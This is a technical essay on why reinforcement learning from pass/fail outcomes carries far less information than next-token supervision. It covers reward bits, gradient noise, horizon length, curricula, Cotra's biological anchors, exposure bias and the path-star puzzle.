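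*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, an undated post on a personal blog, describes a toy experiment in which very small networks were trained to memorise one value out of N. With labels, they needed 2 episodes whatever the value of N. With pass/fail rewards, they needed 19 episodes for 10 options, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500, or about 10, 65 and 300 times as many. These ratios roughly match the 7, 82 and 431 given by the formulas in the table with p set to 1/N. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, since the blogger's attempt to repeat it on one failed.

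The proof that the label carries at least as much information as the reward is also limited to labels that contain everything the checker uses. A demonstration shows only one of the many programs that can solve a coding task. If the tests require a program to finish within a second, a demonstration that takes 0.2 seconds doesn't show whether a slower program would pass. In such cases, a reward can carry information that a demonstration lacks.

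### A ceiling is not an amount learned

Ord warns that his figures are upper limits. The training signal may contain less information, and the model may not learn from all of it.

For pre-training, the limit is probably far above what a model learns from each token late in training. If a forum post begins "My dog is called", no model can reliably predict the name. The name might carry 10 bits, and the update makes that name more likely after those words, but this doesn't help the model predict the next post. Ord's 3 bits per token are roughly the remaining loss, which includes all such unpredictable details.

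A better measure of what is left to learn is how far the loss is above the minimum it could reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average token carries 3.05 bits and would carry 3.00 for the best model of that size. Then 0.05 bits per token are left to learn, and the ratio between what 10,000 tokens provide and what one pass/fail reward provides is 500 instead of 30,000. The real ratio depends on how close the loss is to its minimum, so it shrinks as pre-training continues.

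*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) describes a formal version of this distinction by Jiang and colleagues, who divide the information in a dataset into structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract and a remainder that it cannot predict. For example, the output of a secure random number generator is almost entirely unpredictable to such a learner, even though a program produces every digit. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) also distinguishes delivered from usable information, and expresses the gap as a number of extra checks by a verifier.

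RL has the same problem on a smaller scale. As Zhao notes, a failed test shows that the program is wrong, but not where or why, so even that one bit of information may be hard to use.

A single RL reward can change billions of parameters, but it does so by multiplying a long list of parameter changes by one number, which doesn't add information about the correct answer. The rollouts contain thousands of tokens of new text, but the model wrote that text itself. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris et al.) treats most of the information in the rollouts as noise and locates the relevant part entirely in the rewards, which carry at most k bits for k pass/fail attempts at a prompt.

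The rewards for k attempts carry less than k bits when some attempts share an answer. The four attempts at 17 × 24 gave 408, 398, 418 and 418. At most one of these answers can be right, so either 408, 398 or 418 is rewarded, or none of them is. With only four possible patterns, the four rewards together carry at most 2 bits.

### Where the one-bit limit doesn't apply

A rollout carries at most one bit on average, but a rare success carries much more. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure 0.014. A hundred attempts with one success carry about 8 bits in total, more than four-fifths of them from the success. When a person writes out a correct solution, the model gets such a success without needing the other 99 rollouts.

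The limit of 1 bit per rollout comes from the pass/fail reward, and other RL rewards can carry more. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it. A more realistic reward is the number of unit tests a program passes. With 20 tests there are 21 possible scores, which carry at most 4.4 bits and reduce the gap at 10,000 tokens from a factor of 30,000 to about 6,800. A yes/no judgement at every token could carry up to 1 bit per token.

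More detailed rewards don't guarantee more learning. In the memorising task, the blogger also tried rewarding the networks at each step for getting closer to the target. With 10 options, they needed 7,004 episodes, compared with 19 for pass/fail rewards. With 100 or 500 options, they had not succeeded after 10,000 episodes. The blogger attributes this to the networks collecting partial credit without ever finding the target.

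In RLHF, the reward model learns from people's choices between two answers, and each choice carries at most 1 bit. The reward model can then give a finely graded score to any number of answers, but these scores add no new information about what people want.

Agentic rollouts also contain information that the policy gradient does not use. A model that writes and runs code reads error messages, test logs and files. The model did not write those tokens, so they do not enter the policy gradient's sum, and the update does not train the model to predict them. If 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens in a rollout are tool output, at 3 bits each, the rollout contains 6,000 bits about how software behaves and at most 1 bit of reward. The model can use an error message to repair its program during the same rollout, but any lasting change to its parameters depends on the reward. Patel similarly argues that very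 little of what an entrepreneur learns from starting several companies comes from whether the last one succeeded or failed.

Some bits are also more useful than others. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hasty internet forum comment, which is of very little use, whereas success or failure is nearly always relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, accepts the bit count and attributes RL's success to this difference in usefulness. Ord concedes that, for all these reasons, his argument may be much weaker than it first seems, but he still thinks a millionfold gap probably has practical effects.

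### Ord's conjecture about depth and breadth

Any such effect has to be compatible with what RL had already achieved by 2025, when reasoning models were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Ord's best guess is that RL gives a model great depth in the tasks it trains on but less breadth.

Ord's examples come from the AI company DeepMind, whose earlier RL systems became far better than people at Atari video games and at Go. DeepMind had hoped that a system trained on one Atari game would learn others more easily, but training on one usually interfered with learning another. The Go system could not play noughts and crosses against a child. Pre-training, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that the developer never had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. When a pre-trained model improved on a benchmark, it had usually improved in untested areas as well.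 As developers rely more on RL, Ord expects models to gain fewer unplanned abilities and benchmark scores to become a weaker measure of general ability.

The comparison with Atari and Go is imperfect because those systems learned from scratch, whereas a language model already has broad knowledge from pre-training when RL starts. *RL's Razor* found that RL also tends to preserve that knowledge better than SFT does. If Ord is right, RL is more likely to add little outside the areas it covers than to damage what the model knew before.

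The bit count supports part of this, because a few million bits can't contain a large body of new facts about subjects that the training tasks don't cover. But the limit on total bits is the same whether a developer spreads a million rollouts over a thousand kinds of task or uses them all on competition mathematics, so it doesn't force RL to be narrow. Some of what RL teaches, such as the habit of checking an answer before giving it, could also take few bits to learn and still be useful in subjects that the training didn't cover.

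## Why learning from outcomes takes many attempts

The number of bits in an outcome limits how much a model can learn from it, and with RL the model usually learns less than that. RL updates are noisy, and a hard task may produce no successes at all. The model also has to write each attempt one token at a time before a checker can score it.

### Noise from the rest of the attempt

Suppose an attempt consists of T choices, each between a right and a wrong option, and the reward R is the number of right choices. The model starts with a 50% chance of choosing correctly each time. Each choice has its own parameter, and raising that parameter makes the right option more likely. The developer sees only R.

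The policy gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, multiplies the reward by g_t, the slope of log p for the option the model picked at choice t. At even odds, g_t is +½ for the right option and −½ for the wrong one. Subtracting the average total, T/2, as a baseline and separating choice t's own reward r_t from the others gives the update

$$G_t = \left(r_t - \tfrac12\right) g_t \;+\; \sum_{s \neq t} \left(r_s - \tfrac12\right) g_t$$

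The first term is always ¼, and it is the signal. The second averages zero, because the other choices have nothing to do with choice t, but in any one attempt it can be much larger than ¼. Each of its T − 1 parts is +¼ or −¼, with a variance of 1/16. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(G_t) = \frac{T-1}{16}$$

Averaging over n attempts divides the variance of the noise by n. For a task with T choices, it therefore takes T − 1 attempts to bring the noise's standard deviation down to the size of the signal. That is 100 attempts for 101 choices and 10,000 for 10,001. If the developer could credit each choice with only its own reward, one attempt would be enough.

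Language models share parameters across choices. One extreme would be a separate parameter for each choice, and the other would be a single parameter that controls all T choices. With a single parameter, each attempt would contain T chances to learn it, so about two attempts would be enough for any T. But two attempts of 101 choices each would use 202 choices to learn what could be learned from one correctly credited choice, so the number of tokens needed would still grow with T. Real models are between these extremes, because some of what they learn applies at every step and some only at one.

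The example also adds up partial successes, which a pass/fail reward doesn't do. Suppose instead that an attempt consists of 101 choices and passes if more than half are right. The size of the reward no longer grows with T, but the signal shrinks, because any one choice affects the result only when exactly 50 of the other 100 are right, which happens in 8% of attempts. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal now takes about 157 attempts, a number that also grows in proportion to T.

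### Baselines and value functions

Without the baseline, the variance in the first example would be (T² + T − 1)/16, and 101 choices would take 10,301 attempts instead of 100. Most of that noise comes from multiplying every update by a total that is around 50 whether the attempt was good or bad. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, removes this part of the noise but can't remove the rest, because every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage.

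A value function, such as the network PPO trains to predict future reward, can remove the noise that other choices add to each choice's credit. The developer credits each choice with its immediate reward plus the change in predicted future reward. In the example, a perfect value function predicts half a point from each remaining choice. Making choice t lowers the predicted future reward by ½, so its credit is r_t − ½, which doesn't depend on the rewards from the other choices.

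When the only reward comes at the end, the value at any point is the chance that the attempt will succeed from there. In the earlier multiplication example, the model had written "340 + 68 =" and gave "408" a probability of 0.6, so the value at that point is 0.6. Writing "408" raises it to 1, for a credit of +0.4, and writing "398" lowers it to 0, for a credit of −0.6. The later subtraction error in attempt 3 would no longer reduce the credit for the correct step "17 × 25 = 425".

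However, the value network has to learn those chances from the same noisy outcomes, and early in a long solution it has little information to predict from. If it predicts roughly the same chance of success after every opening, it works no better than an ordinary baseline. It can also take up as much memory as the model itself.

### Measuring the effect of the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how many more samples are needed as the horizon grows. They used RL to train networks to label handwritten digits. At each step the network was shown a random digit, predicted its label, and immediately got a reward of 1 or 0. The task never requires looking more than one step ahead, so they could lengthen the horizon artificially by making the algorithm also credit each reward to roughly the last h predictions. They varied h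 from 1 to 256.

For this setup they derive an approximate formula for the variance of the gradient:

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

Σ is the task's own noise and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong guesses, and neither depends on h. At h = 1 the bracket is zero, so only the task's own noise remains. For larger h the variance is close to a straight line that starts above zero, and the number of guesses the network needs should follow the same pattern.

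The number of guesses needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the horizon h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, the number even fell as h increased. Hilton and colleagues suspect that a problem with their training settings caused this.

The number of samples needed rises linearly with the horizon from a starting value above zero, which is better for RL than strict proportionality. Doubling the horizon doubles the samples needed only once wrong credit is the main source of noise, and Hilton and colleagues are unsure whether any realistic tasks have reached that point. Their test also omits much of what makes long tasks hard, since the digits are independent of each other and the network never has to search for a reward.

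Hilton and colleagues also compare different games and tasks, where the gaps are much larger. To use compute efficiently, a network playing a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as a network of the same size labelling digits with h = 1. A longer horizon is a plausible reason, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. They also estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to play as well as a very large network would after 5 billion steps, which would make people 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. These networks were trained from scratch, and Hilton and colleagues expect a smaller gap for pre-trained models.

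RL needs a lot of experience, but its performance can still be predictable. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, fitted scaling laws to small training runs in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. The laws accurately predicted the performance of runs with up to about 100 times more compute.

### When no attempt succeeds

So far every attempt has received some reward. Suppose instead that an attempt is rewarded only if all T choices are right. A model that guesses each choice at even odds succeeds with probability 2^−T, which is about one in a million at T = 20. RL has nothing to reinforce until the first success, whereas a single demonstration shows the model all 20 right choices.

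A trained language model does much better than even odds at each step, but small error rates compound over a long task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks but only about 1 in 23,000 tasks with 1,000 steps. At 99.9% per step, it completes 37% of the 1,000-step tasks. This is why RL on long tasks depends heavily on how reliable the model already is after pre-training.

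GRPO also wastes any group in which all attempts get the same reward. The table gives the chance of this, assuming independent attempts.

| Pass rate | Wasted groups of 16 | Wasted groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 90% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 85% | 53% |

At a pass rate of 1%, the developer has to generate about 108 rollouts for every group of 16 that the model can learn from. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, that is more than a million tokens. Dropping the other groups before the update saves the computation of training on them, but the model has already generated them. Larger groups waste fewer prompts, though at a pass rate of 1% a typical useful group of 64 still contains only one success.

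### Curricula and self-play

The table shows why developers look for tasks that the model solves about half the time. If the model's pass rate on a prompt is p, two attempts have different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50% and about 2% when p is 1%. Each result also gives the most information, on average, when the pass rate is 50%.

A curriculum keeps the pass rate there by making the tasks harder as the model improves. In the 20-choice example, the developer could first reward the model for getting the first choice right, then the first two, and so on. At each stage, the model nearly always gets the earlier choices right and gets the new one right about half the time. If it needs 10 attempts to learn each new choice, it learns all 20 in 200 attempts. Without the curriculum, it would need about a million attempts to succeed once. The developer could also work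 backwards, starting by supplying the first 19 choices and leaving only the last to the model. For mathematics, the developer could chain short problems together, using the answer to one as a number in the next, and lengthen the chain over time.

Pre-training has less need of this, because a label is informative even when the model's pass rate is very low.

Shortening the task can also help. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested this on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained more stably and performed better when they could use actions that bundled several steps, or when the researchers broke the goal into subgoals. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training.

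Self-play adjusts the difficulty of training automatically. A model playing against a copy of itself faces an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half the games (setting draws aside), and the opponent improves whenever the model does. DeepMind's Go systems learned this way, so nobody had to write a series of increasingly strong opponents for them. But self-play needs a contest with a clear winner. Fixing a bug for a user involves no opponent, so for most work of that kind the developer still has to find tasks of the right difficulty.

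### Longer sequences with more supervision

If a long attempt gives too little feedback, one remedy is to supervise the intermediate steps. Longer sequences then have more labels, so a model should need fewer sequences to learn the task. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that whether this happens depends on the type of network.

They compared transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, with recurrent networks. At each token, a transformer can look back at everything that came before, while a recurrent network carries forward only a fixed-size summary, which it updates with each new token. They use "induction bias" to mean the resulting tendency to solve a problem by applying the same small update repeatedly, much as a proof by induction repeats one step.

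The task was to add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number such as 5. In more than 200,000 training runs, the researchers searched for the smallest training set from which each network could learn the task. In one version, the network learned to output only the final sum. In the others, it also learned to output every running total, either in a list after the input or one by one as the numbers came in. Transformers did better with the list, while recurrent networks did better when they gave the running totals as the numbers came in.

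The table shows how many sequences each type needed in its preferred format, for remainders after division by 5 with sequences of mixed lengths. The LSTM is a widely used recurrent network.

| Longest sequence | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 153 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 107 |
| 20 | 1,700 | 80 |

Raising the maximum sequence length from 5 numbers to 20 roughly halved the number of sequences the LSTM needed, but the transformer needed more than 11 times as many as before, even though each sequence came with more labels. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to transformers learning a separate solution for each length. In a related test, one transformer trained on all lengths from 2 to 10 needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the combined total for nine transformers that were each trained on one length.

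The transformer's problem largely disappeared when every sequence had the same length. It needed 1,100 sequences of length 5 but 470 of length 30 when the task used remainders after division by 50. So transformers can benefit from the extra labels in longer sequences, as long as they don't have to handle many lengths at once.

These experiments also show how a curriculum can fail. The researchers trained an LSTM, using only final answers, to tell whether the sum of up to 20 numbers was odd or even. It needed 13 examples when they filled the training set with the shortest sequences first, and 64 when they mixed the lengths. Short tasks prepared the LSTM for long ones because it could reuse the same step. But a transformer that also learned the running totals needed about a million examples with the shortest sequences first, and only 744 with mixed lengths.

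The version with only final sums is supervised learning, although it resembles learning from outcomes. The network is given the correct sum, whereas in RL it would learn only whether its own guess was right. Even so, transformers failed on all but the smallest problems. For remainders after division by 5, they succeeded only with sequences of up to 5 numbers, and they needed 2,600 of the 3,900 possible sequences. RL would probably have needed even more. However, these were small networks without any pre-training, and a large language model may already know the step it has to repeat.

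### Generating text one token at a time

Even if a model learns as much from a rollout as from a page of existing text, the rollout takes longer to process because the model must generate each token before it can start on the next. For each new token, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory.

A model with 10 billion parameters of 2 bytes each might run on a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. For each generated token, reading the parameters takes about 7 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.02 milliseconds. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 67 seconds, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of that time. With an existing text of the same length, the chip can apply each parameter to all 10,000 positions together, so the arithmetic limits the speed. Processing the whole text and calculating the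 update then takes about 0.6 seconds.

Developers recover most of this loss by generating many attempts in parallel, so that each time the chip reads the parameters, it uses them for every attempt. In the example, about 330 parallel attempts would keep the arithmetic units busy. But the chip also has to store and reread intermediate results for every earlier token of every attempt, and with long rollouts these results fill the memory well before the number of attempts reaches 330.

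Running attempts in parallel doesn't make any single attempt faster. At the same speed, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 11 minutes, and if the others in its batch finish in one minute, much of the hardware sits idle for the remaining ten. Developers can start the next update without waiting, but the slow rollouts then come from an older version of the model, and training on such rollouts has mostly worked less well.

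Agents also have to wait for programs to compile, tests to run and web pages to load. Hilton and colleagues account for running the environment with a simple formula. If N is the size of the model, E the number of steps it takes, and N_e the size of a model that would use as much compute as the environment, the total compute is proportional to (N + N_e)E. Using a model that needs much less compute than its environment is therefore usually inefficient, at least when training from scratch, because a larger model would add little to the compute for each step and would need fewer steps to learn.

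### Effective horizon length

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her draft "biological anchors" report, she estimated the compute needed to train such a system by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Several of her estimates depend on the effective horizon length, the average amount of data a model has to process before one can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition in full.

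Noisy rewards, rare successes and important situations that seldom come up all lengthen the effective horizon, as delays do. Cotra measures it in "subjective seconds". One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second, which for text is about three or four words. She expected training data requirements to grow in proportion to the effective horizon.

Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide to the report gives her three ranges, the compute at the centre of each, and the weight she gave each in her forecast. Three other estimates made up 25% of the weight, and she reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every estimate was much too low.

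| Effective horizon | Range | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |

Going from the short to the long horizon multiplies the compute by 100,000, and Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty. Long horizons also make practice slow. AI Futures Project points out that a model can practise predicting a token a billion times, but playing a billion ten-hour video games would take 10 billion hours.

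The digit experiment supports part of Cotra's assumption. The number of samples needed grew with the horizon, but part of that number was the same at every horizon, so assuming simple proportionality would overstate how many more samples a longer horizon requires. However, the experiment left out rare rewards, which would increase the number needed.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, is more sceptical, though the author calls its conclusion weak. Running a company could have a horizon up to 100 million times longer than balancing a pole on one's hand, based on the length of their feedback loops. But someone learning to run a company gets a lot of useful feedback within hours or days. A model can likewise learn most of what it needs from short tasks and train only briefly on the long one. The author therefore thinks that applying the formula to a task's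 full length would overestimate the compute, and that nobody knows how to measure the right length accurately enough to use it in a forecast.

Cotra's central forecast of about 2050 now looks late to many people who follow AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which made training about 200% more efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed about 30%. The horizon doesn't seem to be the main reason, because keeping only the estimate with a human-sized brain and a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed her result. The higher and lower estimates roughly cancelled out.

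The retrospective also judges Cotra's horizons against METR's measurements. That comparison is shaky because METR measures how long humans take to do the tasks that a trained model can do, while Cotra's horizon is about the data a model needs in order to learn. If agents can practise on short tasks and then succeed at longer ones, as they often did in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a model could complete a day's work without ever training on tasks where the reward takes a day to arrive.

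## Where next-token prediction departs from the user's task

Next-token training does not aim at exactly what users want, which gives developers a reason to train on outcomes despite the expense. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training models to summarise Reddit posts, lists several mismatches, some more convincing than others. The loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking an unexpected synonym. It trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. It also trains the model only on text that people wrote, although in use the model has to continue its own.

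### Every token has the same weight

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and one of them is a digit that decides whether the answer is right. Model A gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 199 tokens a probability of 0.50. Model B gives the correct digit only 0.1 but each of the others 0.51. Model A's loss is 138.0 and model B's is 136.3, so B is the better model by next-token loss, even though it gets the digit wrong nine times out of ten.

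This conflict disappears with enough capacity and data, because a model that predicts both the digit and the phrasing well has a lower loss than either A or B. The digit also follows from the question, so a model can in principle learn to predict it with near certainty, while the choice between "about" and "roughly" will always be partly unpredictable. The criticism therefore applies to models with limited capacity and training, which includes all real models.

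An early experiment at Facebook shows how much the criterion matters. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They scored the results with two standard measures of overlap with the real headline. ROUGE-2 counts how many of the real headline's word pairs the model reproduced, and BLEU counts how much of the model's wording appears in the real headline. They trained some networks only on the next-token loss, and others on that loss followed by RL with one of the two measures as the reward.

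| Trained on | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Next-token loss, then ROUGE-2 | 16.2 | 5.8 |
| Next-token loss, then BLEU | 15.1 | 9.3 |

Training on a score for the whole headline raised that score, but the networks trained on ROUGE-2 scored lower on BLEU than those trained without a whole-headline score. An outcome reward helps the user only to the extent that it measures what the user wants.

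### Errors in the training text

The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 30% of the web's answers to a question are wrong, a model that matches those frequencies gives a wrong answer 30% of the time when sampled from its probabilities.

One way around this is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It works when errors are a minority at every token. It fails when most writers share a misconception, and it can fail even when they don't, because the most probable next token may not lead to the most probable answer.

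Developers can also choose better text, as they do for SFT. This works, but somebody has to judge which texts are good, and a judgement on a whole text is outcome information, as it is in filtered SFT.

### Exposure bias

Ranzato and colleagues gave the name "exposure bias" to the mismatch between teacher forcing and ordinary use, because training exposes the model only to the data and never to its own predictions. A few months earlier, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had described the same problem. After an early mistake, the model may be in a situation unlike anything in its training, where it is likely to make another.

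Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly chooses at each token during training whether the model sees the true previous token or its own guess, and the share of guesses rises as training goes on. On a standard set of captioned photographs, this raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6, and it helped the Google team win a captioning competition that year. Training on the model's own guesses from the start lowered the score to 11.2. Replacing true tokens with random words gave 29.2, so some of the gain came from noise in the input rather than from practice on the model's own mistakes.

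Scheduled sampling has the model continue its own text during training, but still takes the target words from the reference text. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate this flaw with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is the fifth word of the reference, "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk".

Their own method, MIXER, replaces the labels with a score for the finished text. It starts from a network already trained to predict the next token. RL then replaces this training on the last two or three tokens of each text, and extends a few tokens earlier at a time until it covers the whole text. The gradual start was necessary because RL from an untrained network made no progress with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words.

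| Task (measure) | Next-token loss | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

In translation, scheduled sampling achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain without using a whole-text score, which suggests that exposure bias was most of the problem there. In headline generation, scheduled sampling made the results slightly worse, and only the whole-text score helped. So exposure bias can't explain the whole gap between what these networks did after next-token training and what they could do.

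Later work also questioned how serious exposure bias is. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that quality dropped somewhat when models continued their own text instead of human text, but the loss was limited and did not grow as the preceding text got longer. The models tended to recover after a bad start. This evidence comes from open-ended text, where a clumsy sentence does less harm to what follows than a wrong number does in a calculation.

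### Whether errors must grow with length

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that a popular argument against next-token predictors takes their error rate as given. The argument is that they are bound to fail on long tasks, because an error rate of 1% per token leaves only a 13% chance of producing 200 tokens without an error. This describes a model that has learned the task well but sometimes makes errors while carrying it out, and a program that detects those errors and backtracks could correct them. The argument also assumes that only one text is acceptable.

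Researchers in imitation learning, the study of how to copy an expert from recordings of its behaviour, have worked on the same question for longer. Their classic worst case is a copy that never recovers from its first mistake. If the expert earns a point at every step, doubling the length of the task doubles both the number of steps where the copy can make that mistake and the number of points it can lose afterwards, so the points lost on average grow with the square of the length.

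Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that training on the logarithmic loss, which is the next-token loss, avoids this under certain conditions. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{copy}} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{n}$$

Here J is the average reward, R is the maximum reward for one attempt, M is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The formula does not include the length of the task. With a pass/fail reward (R = 1), a million candidates and δ = 1%, about 15,300 demonstrations are enough to bring the copy's success rate within one percentage point of the expert's, whether each demonstration is 10 or 10,000 tokens long.

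The proof works with whole texts instead of single tokens. The log losses in a text add up to the negative log probability of the entire text, so minimising them fits the model to the expert's distribution over whole texts. Standard statistical results limit the error of that fit, given n and M, and that error limits the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. The model gets the same reward as the expert would unless it departs, in which case it loses at most R.

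M must not grow with length, which is reasonable for a transformer because it uses the same parameters at every position. If the expert's choices are partly random, as a writer's are, halving the gap can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, though the number still doesn't depend on length when R is fixed. The biggest assumption is that one of the candidate models reproduces the expert exactly. The theorem bounds only the gap between the model and the expert, so a model that perfectly copies a careless programmer satisfies it.

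In simulated walking and an Atari game, copies trained this way did about as well relative to the expert on long tasks as on short ones. But in the test closest to language, where a model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, the model's shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be a more complicated network for longer sequences. That fits the theory, but most long tasks that people give to a language model would probably also require a more complicated expert.

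### When no model matches the writer

No language model can reproduce the distribution of everything people write, so the biggest condition fails in practice. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each prompt has exactly one right text of 1,000 tokens, and training can produce either of two models. Model C reproduces the right text for 999 of every 1,000 prompts, but for the remaining one, it gives each token of the right text a probability of 0.001. Model D gives each token of every right text a probability of 0.995.

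Model C's average loss is 6.9 per text, all of it from the one prompt it can't handle. Model D's is 5.0, so next-token training selects D. But D gets the whole text right only 0.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for C, whose success rate doesn't depend on length. With texts of 100 tokens, D still has the lower loss and succeeds 61% of the time, but its success rate falls sharply as texts get longer.

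Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this problem in general by measuring how many times further the trained model is from the expert than the best available model is, using a squared distance between distributions over whole texts. With the plain next-token loss, this factor can grow in proportion to the text length H even in well-behaved cases, and in the worst case it has no limit. Smoothing the loss can hold this factor to roughly H if the developer knows the probabilities the expert gave to each token. No objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can do better than order H, even when the expert labels text that the learner wrote.

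Because the theorem uses squared distance, a factor of 1,000 in it becomes a factor of about 32 in the guarantee on success rates. Ignoring constants, if the best available model is guaranteed to be within 1 percentage point of the expert, the trained model is guaranteed only to be within about 32 points.

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. A different estimator, which compares candidate models on whole texts, keeps the factor constant whatever the length, but nobody knows how to run it with a practical amount of computation. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor, given a standard assumption from cryptography. With extra computation, a developer can reduce the factor by a limited amount, for example by half, at least when the vocabulary has only two tokens.

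These limits apply to learning from demonstrations alone. An outcome reward adds information that the theorems do not account for. In the example, checking ten attempts by each model with a program would almost always show that C is better than D.

### The path-star task

The models in that example were good at predicting the next token, but Bachmann and Nagarajan show that next-token training can also fail to produce a good next-token predictor, on an easy puzzle.

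The puzzle is a star-shaped map in which several separate paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the path that ends at a given goal. Suppose the centre is 7, one path runs 7, 3, 12, 40 and another runs 7, 25, 8, 31. The model gets the start 7, the goal 31 and the individual links in random order ("8 to 31", "7 to 3" and so on). The right answer is 7, 25, 8, 31. The only hard part is choosing 25 over 3, and an easy way to do that is to work backwards from 31 to 8 and then to 25.

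Teacher forcing makes this hard to learn. When the model has to predict 8, its input already includes "7, 25" from the true answer, so it can look up the one link that starts at 25. It can find every later point the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later points no longer teaches it anything about working backwards. Only the first choice can still teach it that, and the model gets no credit there for a partly correct method. If it has to combine five operations with ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and one with four operations right does no better than a guess.

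The researchers trained several models on 200,000 examples each, including GPT-2 Large, which was already pre-trained, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as a random choice at the centre would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. Given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end without error, whether or not it led to the goal. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the failure occurs even with two paths of length five.

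Two changes to the training support the explanation. The first had models write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, and even small models without pre-training then solved the puzzle. The second hid the true answer during training, so the models had to predict every point from the map alone. This was usually too hard for them to fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier maps they learned the puzzle and solved new examples.

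*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the failure to exposure bias, because a model that misses the hard token has to continue from its own mistake. But more practice on its own text wouldn't solve this puzzle, since the model's only mistake is at the first step.

It's also unclear whether outcome rewards would solve the problem. If the model writes only the path, a reward for reaching the goal shows whether the first step was right, but the training examples already provided that information. RL would have a better chance if the model could write some working before its answer. A reward for the final path lets the model trace the route backwards first, whereas next-token training on bare answers teaches it to start with the answer. Even then, RL could reinforce this habit only if the model sometimes traced the route backwards on its own.

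### Rare demonstrations with working

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the model has such a habit only some of the time. The task is parity, in which the model sees d numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. Flipping any one number flips the answer, so a method that ignores even one of them does no better than chance. Neural networks seem to need an enormous number of examples to learn this in a single step. The task is easy when the working is written out, because each running product depends only on the previous one and the next number.

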